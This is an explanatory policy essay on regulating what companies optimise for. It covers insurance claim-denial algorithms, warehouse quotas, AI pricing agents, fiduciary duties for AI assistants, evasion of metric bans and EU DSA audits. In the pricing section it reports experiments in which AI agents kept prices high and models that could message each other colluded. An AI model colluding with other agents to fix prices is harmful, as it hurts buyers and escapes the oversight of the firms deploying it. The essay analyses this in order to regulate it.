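An insurer keeps more of its premiums when it pays fewer claims, so a cost-saving target sets its interests directly against its customers'. The best-known suit concerns nH Predict, a model that estimates how long elderly patients will need care after leaving hospital. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used these estimates to override doctors. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run version of public health insurance for older Americans.

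The complaint also alleges that staff had to keep nursing-facility stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length or risk discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, that leaves about five hours either way. UnitedHealth Group denies these allegations in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026).

According to the complaint, only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal a denied claim, and more than 90 per cent of denials are reversed on appeal. If an insurer wrongly denies a claim and pays only when the patient appeals and wins:

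average saving = claim × (1 − share appealed × share of appeals that succeed)

The table applies this to a $10,000 claim, using the complaint's rates and two sets of real ones.

| Rates used | Share appealed | Appeals that succeed | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| The complaint | 0.2% | 90% | $9,982 |
| All Medicare Advantage denials, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | $9,072 |
| Nursing-facility admissions, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | $8,290 |

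The complaint's appeal rate is the wrong one for this case because its footnote cites a study of 2021 Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, which are a different kind of insurance. The 2024 rates for all Medicare Advantage denials come from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. The nursing-facility rates come from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (HHS OIG, 2026), a review of 19 insurers by the health department's inspector general. Patients in that review appealed 90 times as often as the complaint suggests, but a wrong denial would still save the insurer most of the claim's cost on average.

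HHS OIG also found that naviHealth denied 14 per cent of the requests it handled, compared with 11 per cent for insurers that handled requests themselves. Insurers reversed 97 per cent of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. HHS OIG didn't say what part nH Predict played.

The complaint goes too far in treating the reversal rate as the model's error rate. People are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, so unchallenged denials may have been right more often. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) suggests another reason for the high rate. If an insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there would hurt the plan's quality rating. An insurer might therefore reverse a denial before that review even when it believes the denial was right.

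Whatever the true error rate, a cost-savings target can't distinguish right denials from wrong ones. Denying care that the patient doesn't need saves up to $10,000, and wrongly denying needed care saves $8,290 on average at the inspector general's rates, while approving the claim saves nothing. Even if every patient appealed and won, a wrong denial would cost the insurer no more than approval, apart from the paperwork. At the inspector general's rates, the insurer would have to pay a penalty of about $48,500 for each denial overturned on appeal to cancel its average gain from wrong denials.

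Federal law displaced several of the state claims in the suit, but the patients may still argue that UnitedHealth broke its contracts, which said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The company argued that ordinary profit maximisation is not evidence of bad faith, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required it to hand over documents about the tool's development goals and the savings it expected on care after a hospital stay. The order denied the patients' requests for the source code and the company's overall profits. Even if the documents show that UnitedHealth wanted to save money, the patients will still have to show that it let the model replace the doctors.

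By September 2026 the court had not certified the case as a class action, and the patients had until 14 October to name their experts. The *Class Action Complaint* (2023) in a similar suit against Humana repeats the 0.2 per cent figure.

Newer laws require the human judgement that UnitedHealth's contracts promised. Since 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances. An algorithm may assist, but its prediction alone can't justify ending someone's care. Since January 2025, California has required a doctor or another qualified professional, not an AI tool, to make any denial based on medical necessity. Arizona has required a medical director to review each such denial and use independent judgement since July 2026.

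A doctor may sign a denial without giving it much thought. Reporters found in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 denials, though Cigna disputed the account. Reviewers would also have a strong reason to agree with a model if their insurer judged them by how closely they followed it, as the complaint alleges happened to naviHealth's staff. A rule about who decides on claims therefore works better with a second rule about how the company evaluates that person.

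### Limits on a productivity target

Warehouse companies can raise profit by having each worker handle more items an hour. California's AB 701, in force since 2022, lets large warehouse employers set quotas for this work but requires them to give workers a written description of each quota. An employer may not enforce a quota that prevents workers from taking meal and rest breaks, using the toilet or following safety rules. New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have passed similar laws.

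The law sets no maximum speed. Suppose a worker can safely pick 105 items an hour, and breaks and toilet trips take half an hour of her eight-hour shift. She can pick about 787 items in the remaining time, so she can meet a quota of 780, but a quota of 800 would force her to shorten her breaks or work faster than is safe. In the formula from Meta's researchers, J would be output, and the employer may still maximise it as long as workers keep their breaks and their safety.

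In 2024 California fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon replied that it had no fixed quotas, because it judged workers over time against the performance of their whole site. The state considered this exactly the kind of system the law was meant to cover. Workers under a relative target can't know in advance how fast they need to work, and the target rises when everyone speeds up to be safe.

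### What could carry over to AI agents that buy and sell

The rules in these areas restrict different parts of the calculation, and each would work differently on an AI agent.

| Area | What the company may still maximise | What the rules restrict |
|---|---|---|
| RealPage settlement | Landlords' revenue | Inputs: competitors' private data |
| New York and California pricing laws | Revenue | Coordination through shared software |
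| Article 13 (proposed) | Profit from each customer | Outcome: harm to minors and vulnerable people |
| Insurance | Savings on claims | Human review of denials |
| Warehouse quotas | Output per worker | Outcome: lost breaks and unsafe work |

Fish and colleagues name Delta and Virgin Atlantic among the airlines that have adopted generative AI tools for pricing. A rule about inputs is fairly easy to apply to these systems, but it wouldn't have prevented the high prices in the experiments, because the GPT-4 agents saw only their rivals' prices and their own results, which most online shops can see too.

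Rules against coordination may become easier to enforce once agents can write to each other, because a court could examine their messages. Fish and colleagues cite an experiment by the AI testing company Andon Labs, in which models that could communicate with each other did so to collude. If one shop's agent emails another's to propose a minimum price and the second agent accepts, the exchange looks like ordinary price fixing. A court would still have to decide whether the agents' messages bind companies whose managers never read them.

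A person can't review every price when an agent changes thousands a day. They could review the agent's instructions instead, and the experiments suggest this would help, since adding one passage lowered prices. But neither set of instructions mentioned collusion, so reading them wouldn't be enough. The company would have to test the instructions in a simulated market before using them.

Shopping agents could push prices down. An agent that checks 200 sellers in a few seconds makes undercutting more profitable, and it can withhold the personal details that a seller needs to personalise a price. Both effects depend on the agent working for the buyer and not for whichever seller pays a commission. The same conflict of interest arises in financial advice.

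To cap prices at the competitive level, a regulator would have to calculate that level. In the simulated market it is known to be $1.47 because the researchers wrote the demand formula, but nobody has such a formula for hotel rooms. A regulator could instead follow the example of the quota laws and set a limit that inspectors can check, such as forbidding pricing agents to respond to a rival's recent prices. This would prevent an agent from punishing a rival for undercutting it, but also from matching a rival's discount, which is one of the main ways that competition lowers prices.

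## Should AI providers owe their users loyalty?

There is a good case for requiring AI providers to be loyal to people who depend on them for advice or companionship. A duty of loyalty would forbid a company from putting user retention or advertising revenue above its users' interests, and a court could enforce it without proof of harm. It is much less certain that a chatbot's caring manner is enough to create such a duty, so a legislature would probably have to impose it. Financial advisers already owe a duty of loyalty, and their experience suggests that the duty is compatible with profit but can become little more than a requirement to disclose conflicts of interest.

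People hire doctors and lawyers for expertise they lack, which also makes it hard for them to check the work. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) gives two standard justifications for fiduciary duties. One is that clients hand over power and become vulnerable to its misuse. The other, from economics, is that nobody can write a contract covering every decision an expert will make, so the law supplies the terms the client would have insisted on. Both apply fairly well to AI, since few users read the terms of service and none could specify in advance how a model should respond to their requests.

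### Information fiduciaries and wrongful engagement

The law professor Jack Balkin applied this reasoning to online companies in *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (2014). A doctor may not use a patient's diagnosis against him. Balkin argued that companies entrusted with sensitive data should have a similar duty to their users, whatever their terms of service say. He thought the duties should vary with the service and the kind of dependence it encourages, so Google's would not be exactly the same as a psychotherapist's.

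Balkin also hoped to avoid a First Amendment problem. A lawyer generally has no free speech right to reveal a client's secrets, even though a stranger who learns them may be free to publish them. If online companies were fiduciaries too, a law that stopped them from using data against their users might survive a First Amendment challenge for the same reason.

In December 2018, more than a dozen Democratic senators introduced the Data Care Act, which was based on this idea. It didn't pass, and its sponsors reintroduced it in later years. The 2019 version was quite narrow. It prohibited a company from using data to benefit itself to a user's detriment, but only if this caused foreseeable and material physical or financial harm, or would be unexpected and highly offensive to a reasonable user. It probably would have allowed a feed that kept someone awake for an extra hour.

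Richards and Hartzog (2022) propose a stronger version in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law*. Loyalty can mean obeying someone or serving their best interests. A lawyer normally follows a client's instructions even when they are unwise, whereas a trustee who manages a teenager's money may refuse to buy him a sports car. Richards and Hartzog prefer the best-interests version because most users can't give informed instructions about data and design. A company would owe the duty if it invited people's trust, they made themselves vulnerable by trusting it, and it controlled both their data and what they saw. The company could not then design products that conflicted with their best interests. The duty would extend only as far as users had made themselves vulnerable, so a music app would not be responsible for a listener's pension.

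In *Against Engagement* (2024), Richards and Hartzog proposed a new legal wrong, "wrongful engagement". An organisation would commit it by using personal data or product design "in an unfair, deceptive, or abusive way" to affect how much people take part in a service. Participation includes how long people stay, how often they return and how much they reveal. Richards and Hartzog accept that much engagement is harmless or good, such as losing oneself in a film or learning a language with an app.

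This definition depends almost entirely on the words "unfair, deceptive, or abusive". Any service that uses autoplay has designed a tool to influence participation, so a court would still have to decide whether autoplay was unfair. As Richards and Hartzog admit, existing consumer law struggles with that question. A deception claim requires a material misrepresentation, and a company can answer an unfairness claim by pointing to the benefits of a free service. The most useful word is probably "abusive", which comes from Congress's 2010 financial reform law. Under that law, a company acts abusively if it takes unreasonable advantage of a consumer's reasonable reliance on it to act in her interests. The federal rule covers only financial products, but a legislature could extend it to chatbots.

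### Khan and Pozen's objections

Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen set out the best-known objections to a duty of loyalty in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Their main example was Facebook, whose directors already owe duties to shareholders. What is good for users is often bad for shareholders, so Khan and Pozen warned that directors could be in the "untenable position" of having to breach one duty to fulfil the other. If the law resolved this conflict by putting shareholders first, the duty to users would mean very little.

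Khan and Pozen also doubted that Facebook could be loyal to users while it depended on targeted advertising. Advertisers are its only paying customers, and Balkin had ruled out dismantling that business model. They didn't accept the comparison with doctors either. A doctor needs a patient's history to treat her, but Facebook can pass on people's messages without tracking them across the web. They cited surveys in which more than two-thirds of users didn't know that Facebook used their data to classify their interests, so these users could hardly have consented to the relationship as a client does. They also thought the free speech advantage was probably illusory.

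They worried most that the idea would displace stronger regulation. They traced much of the harm to Facebook's business model and market dominance, and feared that a fiduciary law would make legislators complacent about both. Facebook could drop a few notorious practices, call itself trustworthy and escape a break-up. Pozen told the Los Angeles Review of Books that such a law might also displace state law. This concern was realistic, because Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain had suggested in *A Grand Bargain to Make Tech Companies Trustworthy* (2016) that companies that accepted the duties would, in exchange, get one set of national rules in place of varying state ones.

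The objection about shareholders is the easiest to answer. Tuch, in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021), argues that company law would require directors to respect the duty to users, because directors may not knowingly have a company break the law and this duty would be part of the law. Some Delaware companies already owe duties to customers while their directors owe duties to shareholders. Goldman Sachs often acts as a fiduciary for its customers, and BlackRock was managing $8.68 trillion for its clients at the end of 2020.

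Tuch answers Khan and Pozen's objection about the business model by arguing that a strong temptation to exploit clients is often the reason for imposing a fiduciary duty. He concedes that a strict duty might force large changes and cut off some income, but thinks Khan and Pozen should welcome this. Richards and Hartzog acknowledge that targeted advertising could not continue in its current form. Khan and Pozen's objection is therefore much stronger against a weak duty, which would leave the advertising business as it is.

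Legal argument can't settle whether a duty of loyalty would displace other reforms. Richards and Hartzog call the choice between loyalty and other reforms a false one, since even a loyal company may need to be broken up. A statute could at least reduce the risk by leaving stricter state laws in force.

Some of these objections are weaker for AI assistants. An assistant gives individual advice, as a lawyer does, and often needs sensitive information to do it well. Many users also pay for the service. But a provider that sells advertisements in its assistant has the conflict that Khan and Pozen described at Facebook.

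### Lange's argument for AI assistants

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, published in August, makes a narrower argument than Balkin's. It covers AI assistants that a company hosts and people use over long periods, and leaves aside social media and models that people run on their own computers. It has four steps:

1. The developer has control. It decides how the assistant behaves, what it remembers and when it intervenes, and it can change any of this later. These choices affect users' time, attention, mental health and judgement.
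2. Users are vulnerable to those choices. They can't inspect the training or the tests, and changing the settings or leaving doesn't protect them from decisions made for the company's own reasons.
3. Users come to rely on the developer. Over months they share information, customise the assistant and may become attached to it, all of which makes leaving costly.
4. The developer has undertaken to act in their interests. It did so by designing an assistant that shows attentiveness, constancy and concern, and so invites them to rely on it.

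Control over someone's important interests isn't enough to make a provider a fiduciary, because employers have that control over their staff without being fiduciaries. A fiduciary must also undertake to act in the other person's interests. According to Lange, courts can recognise such an undertaking even when the written contract denies it. He thinks three things strengthen it: what the product is for, how much personal information it invites, and how long people are meant to use it. A general-purpose assistant that someone has customised and used for months would qualify.

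A developer that crosses this threshold owes its users loyalty, care, candour and good faith. Care includes a duty to look for harm that builds up too slowly for a user to notice. Candour requires the developer to tell users about important changes to the assistant, and good faith limits why it may make those changes.

### A conflict of interest without proven harm

A trustee who invests the trust's money in a business she partly owns has breached her duty even if the investment does well. The beneficiary is entitled to a decision made without that conflict, and doesn't have to prove a loss. Lange applies the same rule to engagement targets, and distinguishes them from other measures a developer might use:

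- Signals that really track benefit to the user create no conflict.
- Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect proxy, so relying on them is first of all a question of care. It becomes disloyal if the company knows that the ratings mislead and leaves the problem alone because fixing it would cost engagement.
- Metrics tied to retention or revenue create a conflict of interest, because they bring the company's own interest into decisions about how to treat the user.

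On this view, the thumbs-up reward in OpenAI's April 2025 update raises a question about the duty of care. If OpenAI also chose that version partly because people came back more often, as *The New York Times* reported, that choice involved a conflict of interest.

This would give adults considerably more protection. The 30-year-old whose companion says "I missed you" has almost none under the American chatbot statutes. Under Lange's account, she could object that the company chose the greeting to bring users back the next day. She could object to "How did your exam go?" for the same reason, although a rule against particular phrases would allow it. She would not need to prove the kind of injury that Kaley had to prove in Los Angeles for either objection.

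How far this reasoning extends is debatable. Every subscription business wants its customers to renew, and people often renew because the product is good. Lange says that companies may make a profit and consider commercial factors, but that a conflict exists whenever engagement and users' welfare diverge, which he thinks happens often in commercial assistants. But a company could reply that its retention figures mostly reflect usefulness, and a court would then have to examine users' welfare after all. A strict rule against using retention in design decisions would avoid that inquiry, but it would also forbid some harmless decisions.

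Lange takes a three-stage remedy from fiduciary law. A developer must eliminate the conflict if it can, for instance by no longer earning more when people use the assistant more. Otherwise it must neutralise the conflict, so that its commercial interest doesn't influence the design. He suggests separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who train and test the assistant, bringing in independent reviewers, recording the reasons for decisions and making named people accountable for them. If the developer can neither eliminate nor neutralise the conflict, it must stop the conflicted activity.

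Lange expects neutralising to be harder for AI than for financial advice. A firm can separate an adviser's commission from her advice, but training may build the engagement target into the model. If so, it isn't clear what the company would have to do. A narrow reading would require it only to stop using retention and revenue to train and select models, while a broad reading would require it to withdraw an assistant already trained that way.

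Good faith can also conflict with the other duties. Lange imagines a developer that makes its assistant disagree with users more often, for their own good, even though it expects engagement to fall. Even if the developer announces and explains the change, he considers it a breach if users never authorised it, although he would allow changes needed to obey the law or prevent abuse. A company trying to fix sycophancy might therefore have to offer some users the old, more agreeable version.

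### Does a caring manner amount to a promise?

The undertaking is the weakest step in Lange's argument. It has some support, because people can become fiduciaries through their conduct. Benthall and Shekman note that courts may recognise the duty when someone cultivates trust, claims expertise and gives advice on which another person relies completely. A chatbot that discusses a user's marriage every night for a year comes close to meeting these conditions.

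But friendliness is common in commerce and usually involves no promise. A shop assistant who remembers a customer's name, asks after her children and earns a commission on the sofa he sells her is still only a salesman. An undertaking requires more, such as a commitment to put her interests ahead of the shop's. "I'm always here for you" goes some way towards such a commitment, and "I'll find you the best deal, whoever pays us" comes much closer.

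It also matters who makes the commitment. On Character.ai, a user may have written the character that promises devotion. Lange can answer that the company designed the system and profits from the reliance, but that is a weaker basis for a duty than a promise the company chose to make. The company could also argue that reliance is unreasonable once the user knows she is talking to a machine. The notices that California and New York require don't settle this, because they tell users that the chatbot isn't human, but not whose interests it serves.

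A test that depends on manner would also be easy to avoid. A company could make its assistant curt, keep the assistant's memory and its own retention target, and argue that it had never offered to look after anyone. Lange's other factors would cover some of these products. A statute could cover them more reliably by attaching the duty of loyalty to an activity, such as giving personal advice or operating an AI companion, as the law does for investment advice.

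### What finance shows

Under American law, anyone in the business of giving investment advice for pay generally owes clients a fiduciary duty. The duty also covers robo-advisers, automated services that ask about a client's goals and attitude to risk and then choose and manage a portfolio.

Many robo-advisers charge a percentage of the client's assets, which removes the incentive to sell whichever product pays the highest commission. But *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (Feng, Li and Liu, 2025) describes other conflicts of interest. A service may favour its own company's funds, earn money from where it sends clients' orders, or design its opening questions to sell a premium version.

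An investment adviser must either eliminate a conflict of interest or disclose it fully enough for the client to give informed consent. In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) applied this duty to Charles Schwab's robo-adviser. The service charged no advisory fee but put part of each portfolio in cash at Schwab's bank, which lent the money out at a profit. The SEC found that, by Schwab's own data, the cash would lower clients' returns in most market conditions, and that the company had misled clients about how it set the amount. Schwab paid $187 million without admitting or denying the findings. It could probably have kept the same portfolios if it had disclosed the conflict honestly.

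The SEC's proposal of 26 July 2023 was stricter. According to Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025), it was meant to stop firms from using predictive technology to influence investors for the firms' benefit and to the investors' detriment. A firm would have had to check whether the technology took the firm's interests into account when dealing with investors. If this put the firm's interests ahead of theirs, the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect, rather than just disclose it.

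Suppose a broker earns money on every trade and tests two notifications. Customers trade twice a month after one and five times a month after the other. A broker must already act in a customer's best interest when it recommends an investment, but it could argue that a notification isn't a recommendation. That argument would not have worked under the proposal, which covered any use of the technology to engage with investors. It was one of the few American proposals to restrict what a system used by adults can be optimised for.

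The financial industry mainly objected that the definition was too broad. *SEC Withdraws Several Proposed Regulations* quotes part of the definition, which began with any "analytical, technological, or computational function, algorithm, model, correlation matrix" or similar method. Critics said this could include a spreadsheet. The Insured Retirement Institute, a trade association, told 401(k) Specialist that the proposal's burdens could discourage innovation and make it harder to serve clients (*SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*). Firms also argued that their existing duties were sufficient.

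The complaint about breadth was fair, because firms would have had to examine many harmless tools to show that they contained no conflict. But the SEC could have narrowed the definition to systems that learn from customers' behaviour and kept the rest. Instead, under new leadership, it withdrew this proposal and 13 others on 12 June 2025. The SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025) states that any future action would need a new proposal. The older duties remain. No firm had to follow the proposed rule, so nobody knows how well it would have worked.

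Financial advisory firms have owed loyalty to their clients for decades while earning profits for their owners, which largely answers Khan and Pozen's worry about shareholders. Their doubts about business models have more support in finance, because a firm can often keep a profitable conflict of interest by disclosing it in a document that few clients read.

### Which laptop should she buy?

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant which laptop to buy for editing video, and the assistant's maker earns a commission from some manufacturers.

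| Laptop | Price | Worth to her | Her gain or loss | Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $900 | $1,200 | +$300 | $0 |
| B | $1,000 | $1,150 | +$150 | $50 |
| C, too slow for her software | $1,100 | $700 | −$400 | $80 |

If the company has only a duty to disclose, the assistant may recommend C as long as it mentions the commission. A wary user might then look elsewhere, but she wouldn't learn from the notice that C is too slow or that she would be $700 better off with A.

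A duty of care rules out C, because the assistant has to ask what she needs the laptop for, and competent advice would take her software into account. The assistant could still recommend B, which meets her needs. Care sets a minimum standard for the advice, and the company may be able to meet it while favouring the manufacturer that pays.

Loyalty requires the assistant to recommend A, because choosing B would cost the user $150 so that the company could earn $50. The company may still show an advertisement for B next to the answer, as long as the payment doesn't influence the answer. OpenAI has promised this separation for ChatGPT, and a duty of loyalty would make it a legal obligation.

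Hiding the commissions from the model would not be enough to remove the conflict of interest. If the company tested two versions of the assistant and released the one that earned more per conversation, that version could favour B even if it had no information about the commissions. The staff who choose between versions would also have to ignore advertising revenue.

The company might instead charge every manufacturer the same $50. It would then have no reason to prefer B to A, but it would still earn nothing if she kept her old laptop. If a new $80 battery would make that laptop last another two years, a loyal assistant would have to tell her so.

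She may also want C because she likes how it looks. Under the best-interests version of loyalty, the assistant might try to steer her away from it, as a trustee would with a teenager. But she is an adult buying a laptop, so it seems better for the assistant to warn her that C is too slow and then help her buy it if she still wants to.

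## Can rules about optimisation targets be checked and enforced?

Regulators can check an optimisation target if they can read a company's experiment records, but companies can easily evade a rule that names a single metric. Published audits under the EU's Digital Services Act have mostly checked procedures and revealed little about what feeds optimise for. Rules about visible features are easier to check than rules about targets, and companies would find it harder to evade rules about measured effects. But the limits and prompts that researchers have studied often changed behaviour less than their designers hoped.

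### How to obey a ban and keep the target

Suppose a law forbids companies to optimise for time spent. A company deletes session length from its training data and starts choosing between versions by the share of test users who return within seven days. It tests three changes to its app, with these invented results:

| Version | Minutes per user per week | Users who return within seven days |
|---|---|---|
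| Current app | 120 | 60% |
| Better search | 110 | 62% |
| Autoplay | 155 | 64% |
| Daily streaks | 150 | 66% |

Before the ban, the company would have launched autoplay and gained 35 minutes a week. Now it launches streaks and gains 30, without breaking the law.

The more closely return visits track time spent, the more of the gain in time a company keeps when it selects for return visits instead. If the results of many tests follow a bell curve, the share it keeps equals, on average, the correlation between the two measures. With a correlation of 0.8, a company that could have added ten minutes by selecting for time still adds eight by selecting for return visits.

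When a rule bans one optimisation target, a company can switch to a similar one that is still allowed. *Platform Adaptation Under Governance Interventions* (Shu and Wei, 2026) calls this "adjacent substitution". If a regulator bans targets for both time spent and return visits, for example, the company can optimise for messages sent or subscriptions renewed. Banning every target that correlates with time spent would rule out most measures of whether people like the product.

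A company can also rename its target. Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" metric, for example, still counted comments and reshares. Or a company can apply the target only when choosing which model to release, which a rule about training wouldn't cover. The proposed KIDS Act has the opposite weakness for chatbots, since its Article 14 doesn't expressly mention training.

OpenAI could comply with a ban on optimising for time spent and still track return visits, which its *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) describes as a sign of usefulness. The company's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* reports record numbers of daily and weekly users.

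### Where a rule can apply

| What the rule covers | How to check it | How to get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated target | Read staff goals, bonus schemes and launch decisions | Rename the metric or use a correlated one |
| Training signals | Inspect data and code | Train on permitted data, then release the version people use most |
| Features | Open the app | Build a similar feature that the rule doesn't name |
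| Measured outcomes | Analyse usage logs or run a randomised test | Choose a flattering measure or group of users |

Features are by far the easiest to check, since anyone with a phone can see whether videos play automatically. This may be why regulators often start with them. Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026) reports that the Commission issued preliminary findings about addictive design on both platforms in July 2026. Regulating features is less useful for chatbots, because the same text box can produce a homework answer or a plea not to leave.

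Rules about outcomes are the hardest to evade. If a rule forbids design changes that increase the share of 14-year-olds using an app after midnight, a company can't get around it by renaming its optimisation target. But school holidays can also raise that share, so the regulator needs a comparison group to tell whether the design change caused the increase.

The Commission came closer to assessing outcomes on 6 November 2026, when it issued preliminary findings about TikTok's "rabbit holes". According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the more someone interacts with one kind of video, the more the feed recommends similar ones, even when they are about sadness or body image. To fix this, TikTok would have to change how the feed responds to users, not just remove a button. Isola (2026) thinks the findings also matter for other very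 large platforms with similar feeds (*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*).

### Reading the company's own records

The DSA lets the Commission require a very large platform to explain the design, logic and testing of its algorithms. The testing matters most, because a record of launch decisions can reveal a target that does not appear in any policy document.

An inspector could look for launches where two measures favoured different versions. Suppose that in 40 of a company's 200 launches last year, one version had more return visits and the other had better satisfaction scores. If the company chose the version with more return visits in 36 of those 40 launches, return visits were its target in practice, whatever it called them. This method would expose the switch from time spent to seven-day returns, and it works equally well for chatbots.

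The method depends on complete records, and a company that expects inspections may write down less. A law could require the company to log the versions it compared, how each performed on every measure, and why it chose the one it did. Where an AI agent does the tuning, as at Meta, inspectors could also read the objective the operator gave it.

### What the audits found and missed

The DSA requires each very large platform to hire an independent auditor every year. Albert reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that three accounting firms did 17 of the first 19 audits. The firms' methods come from financial auditing, where a control that works today will probably work tomorrow, but a recommender may behave differently next week because it has learned from new data.

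*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. One question was whether users' settings changed their recommendations. YouTube's auditors reported that they did, but not by how much. Meta's auditors confirmed that the settings existed and were easy to reach. TikTok's auditors said they couldn't get enough evidence for the whole period.

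Solarova and colleagues found that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditors admitted the limits of their work, while YouTube received positive conclusions based on claims without supporting statistics. An auditor who wants to keep a client therefore has a reason to test and disclose less. The researchers read only the public versions of the audit reports, and the confidential versions may contain some of the missing figures.

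The auditors of Facebook and Instagram also missed the fault behind the Amsterdam ruling on users' choice of feed, although outsiders had noticed it. Four months before the ruling, Holznagel (2025) pointed out in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that the auditors had raised no objection.

Holznagel also found that the large accounting firms expressly gave no assurance on the design of the algorithms. Several of them did not audit compliance with the duties to assess and reduce risk where the Commission was already investigating, so their audits did not cover the most disputed questions. FTI Consulting did audit X's compliance with those duties and found failings. Albert reports that X then replaced FTI with BDO, which withheld its conclusions on everything under investigation.

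Reported results improved in the second round of audits. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 reports and finds no negative opinions on recommender duties, compared with 13 to 25 per cent on different parts of those duties a year earlier. Many services still gave too little detail about how they weigh different factors. One service received a negative opinion for infinite scroll and time-limited offers, which shows that an auditor can object to a design under the existing rules. KPMG has an interest in the reputation of these audits, since it audited TikTok in the first round.

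The companies' own risk reports have similar gaps. Isola's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* reviews the reports of Facebook, Instagram and TikTok for 2023 to 2025. Meta's reports contained no separate analysis of addictive design. TikTok added a category for online well-being in 2024, a few months after the Commission opened its case. It reworded the category in 2025 but left its remedies largely unchanged.

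Reporting a risk doesn't necessarily lead a company to reduce it. In a case about scam advertisements, the European Commission notes that the risk stayed largely the same across Meta's first four annual reports (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). By the latest round of reports, most companies were comparing their child protection with the Commission's guidelines. But Scott and Jahangir caution that the reports don't address whether companies are keeping users safe (*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, 2026).

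### Access for researchers

Article 40 of the DSA lets approved researchers request a very large platform's internal data to study serious risks. For example, a team could request data on how teenagers' night-time use changed after the platform introduced a new ranking model. The detailed rules took effect only on 29 October 2025, and KPMG found no such requests during the second audit period. A company may also ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets, and it is likely to claim that its experiment results are trade secrets.

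A separate right covers data that anyone can already see, such as public posts. Companies have resisted giving even this access. Schjødt's *Addictive platform design under DSA scrutiny* records that in October 2025 the Commission adopted preliminary findings against TikTok over researchers' access. Researchers can learn from public posts what spreads on a platform, but not which version a company rejected.

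### Tests from outside

Researchers can also test a feed without the company's help by creating accounts and automating their behaviour. Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025), in *AutoLike*, built a program that uses TikTok on an Android phone. It scores each video from 0 to 1 for how closely it matches a chosen topic and for how negative it is, then likes it, watches it or skips it. It learns which actions bring the feed closer to a goal, using this reward:

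reward = 1 − (distance from the goal / largest possible distance)

If the goal is very negative content about mental health, the target scores are 1 for topic and 1 for negativity. A video that scores 0.9 for topic and 0.7 for negativity is 0.32 away from the goal. The largest possible distance is about 1.41, so the reward is 0.78. The program made TikTok show twice as much negative mental health content as in a controlled comparison.

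The program was looking for this content, so the result shows what the feed recommends to someone who keeps responding to such content, not what a typical teenager sees. It is still useful evidence in a case about rabbit holes. A regulator could repeat the test after TikTok changes its feed to see whether the program finds the same content as easily.

In 2022 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's controls for rejecting recommendations. Nearly 23,000 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a button for rejecting a video. Mozilla randomly assigned which feedback the button sent to YouTube, and for a comparison group it sent none. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43 per cent of unwanted recommendations, and "Not interested" prevented 11 per cent. An audit that only confirmed that the buttons existed would have missed this difference. YouTube disputed the study's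 approach.

Randomised tests give the best evidence of a design's effects, but detecting small effects requires many people. When people left Facebook or Instagram, their mood changed by about 0.05 standard deviations. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that small, researchers need roughly 6,300 people in each group. Recruiting them could take an academic team months. A large platform can assign that many users to a test almost instantly, so a regulator would do better to specify the measures in advance, order the platform to run the test and have someone independent analyse the results.

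### Do restrictions change behaviour?

From 2019, Chinese law limited minors to 90 minutes of gaming on most days and three hours on public holidays, and banned play from 10 p.m. to 8 a.m. David Zendle and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 7 billion hours of play from before and after the change and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming had become less common. The odds of heavy play on an account in a given week were 14% higher after the change, an increase the researchers considered too small to matter.

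The data didn't record players' ages, so adults' play could have masked a fall in heavy gaming among children. It also covered only one segment of the industry, and companies outside it may have enforced the limit better. The study is therefore good evidence that the law didn't reduce heavy gaming overall, but weak evidence about its effect on children. Some children probably played on adults' accounts, and the same workaround would weaken the time limits Meta accepted in its settlement with the American states.

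The evidence on prompts is mixed. TikTok's 60-minute prompt barely reduced teenagers' use. An app called one sec did much better by making people wait and take a breath before a chosen app opened. David Grüning and colleagues (2023) followed 280 one sec users for six weeks. The users abandoned 36 per cent of their attempts to open the chosen apps, and by the end they were trying to open them 37 per cent less often than in the first week. But the study had no comparison group, and its participants had installed one sec because they wanted to cut down. Teenagers who want to keep scrolling may learn to wait out the delay.

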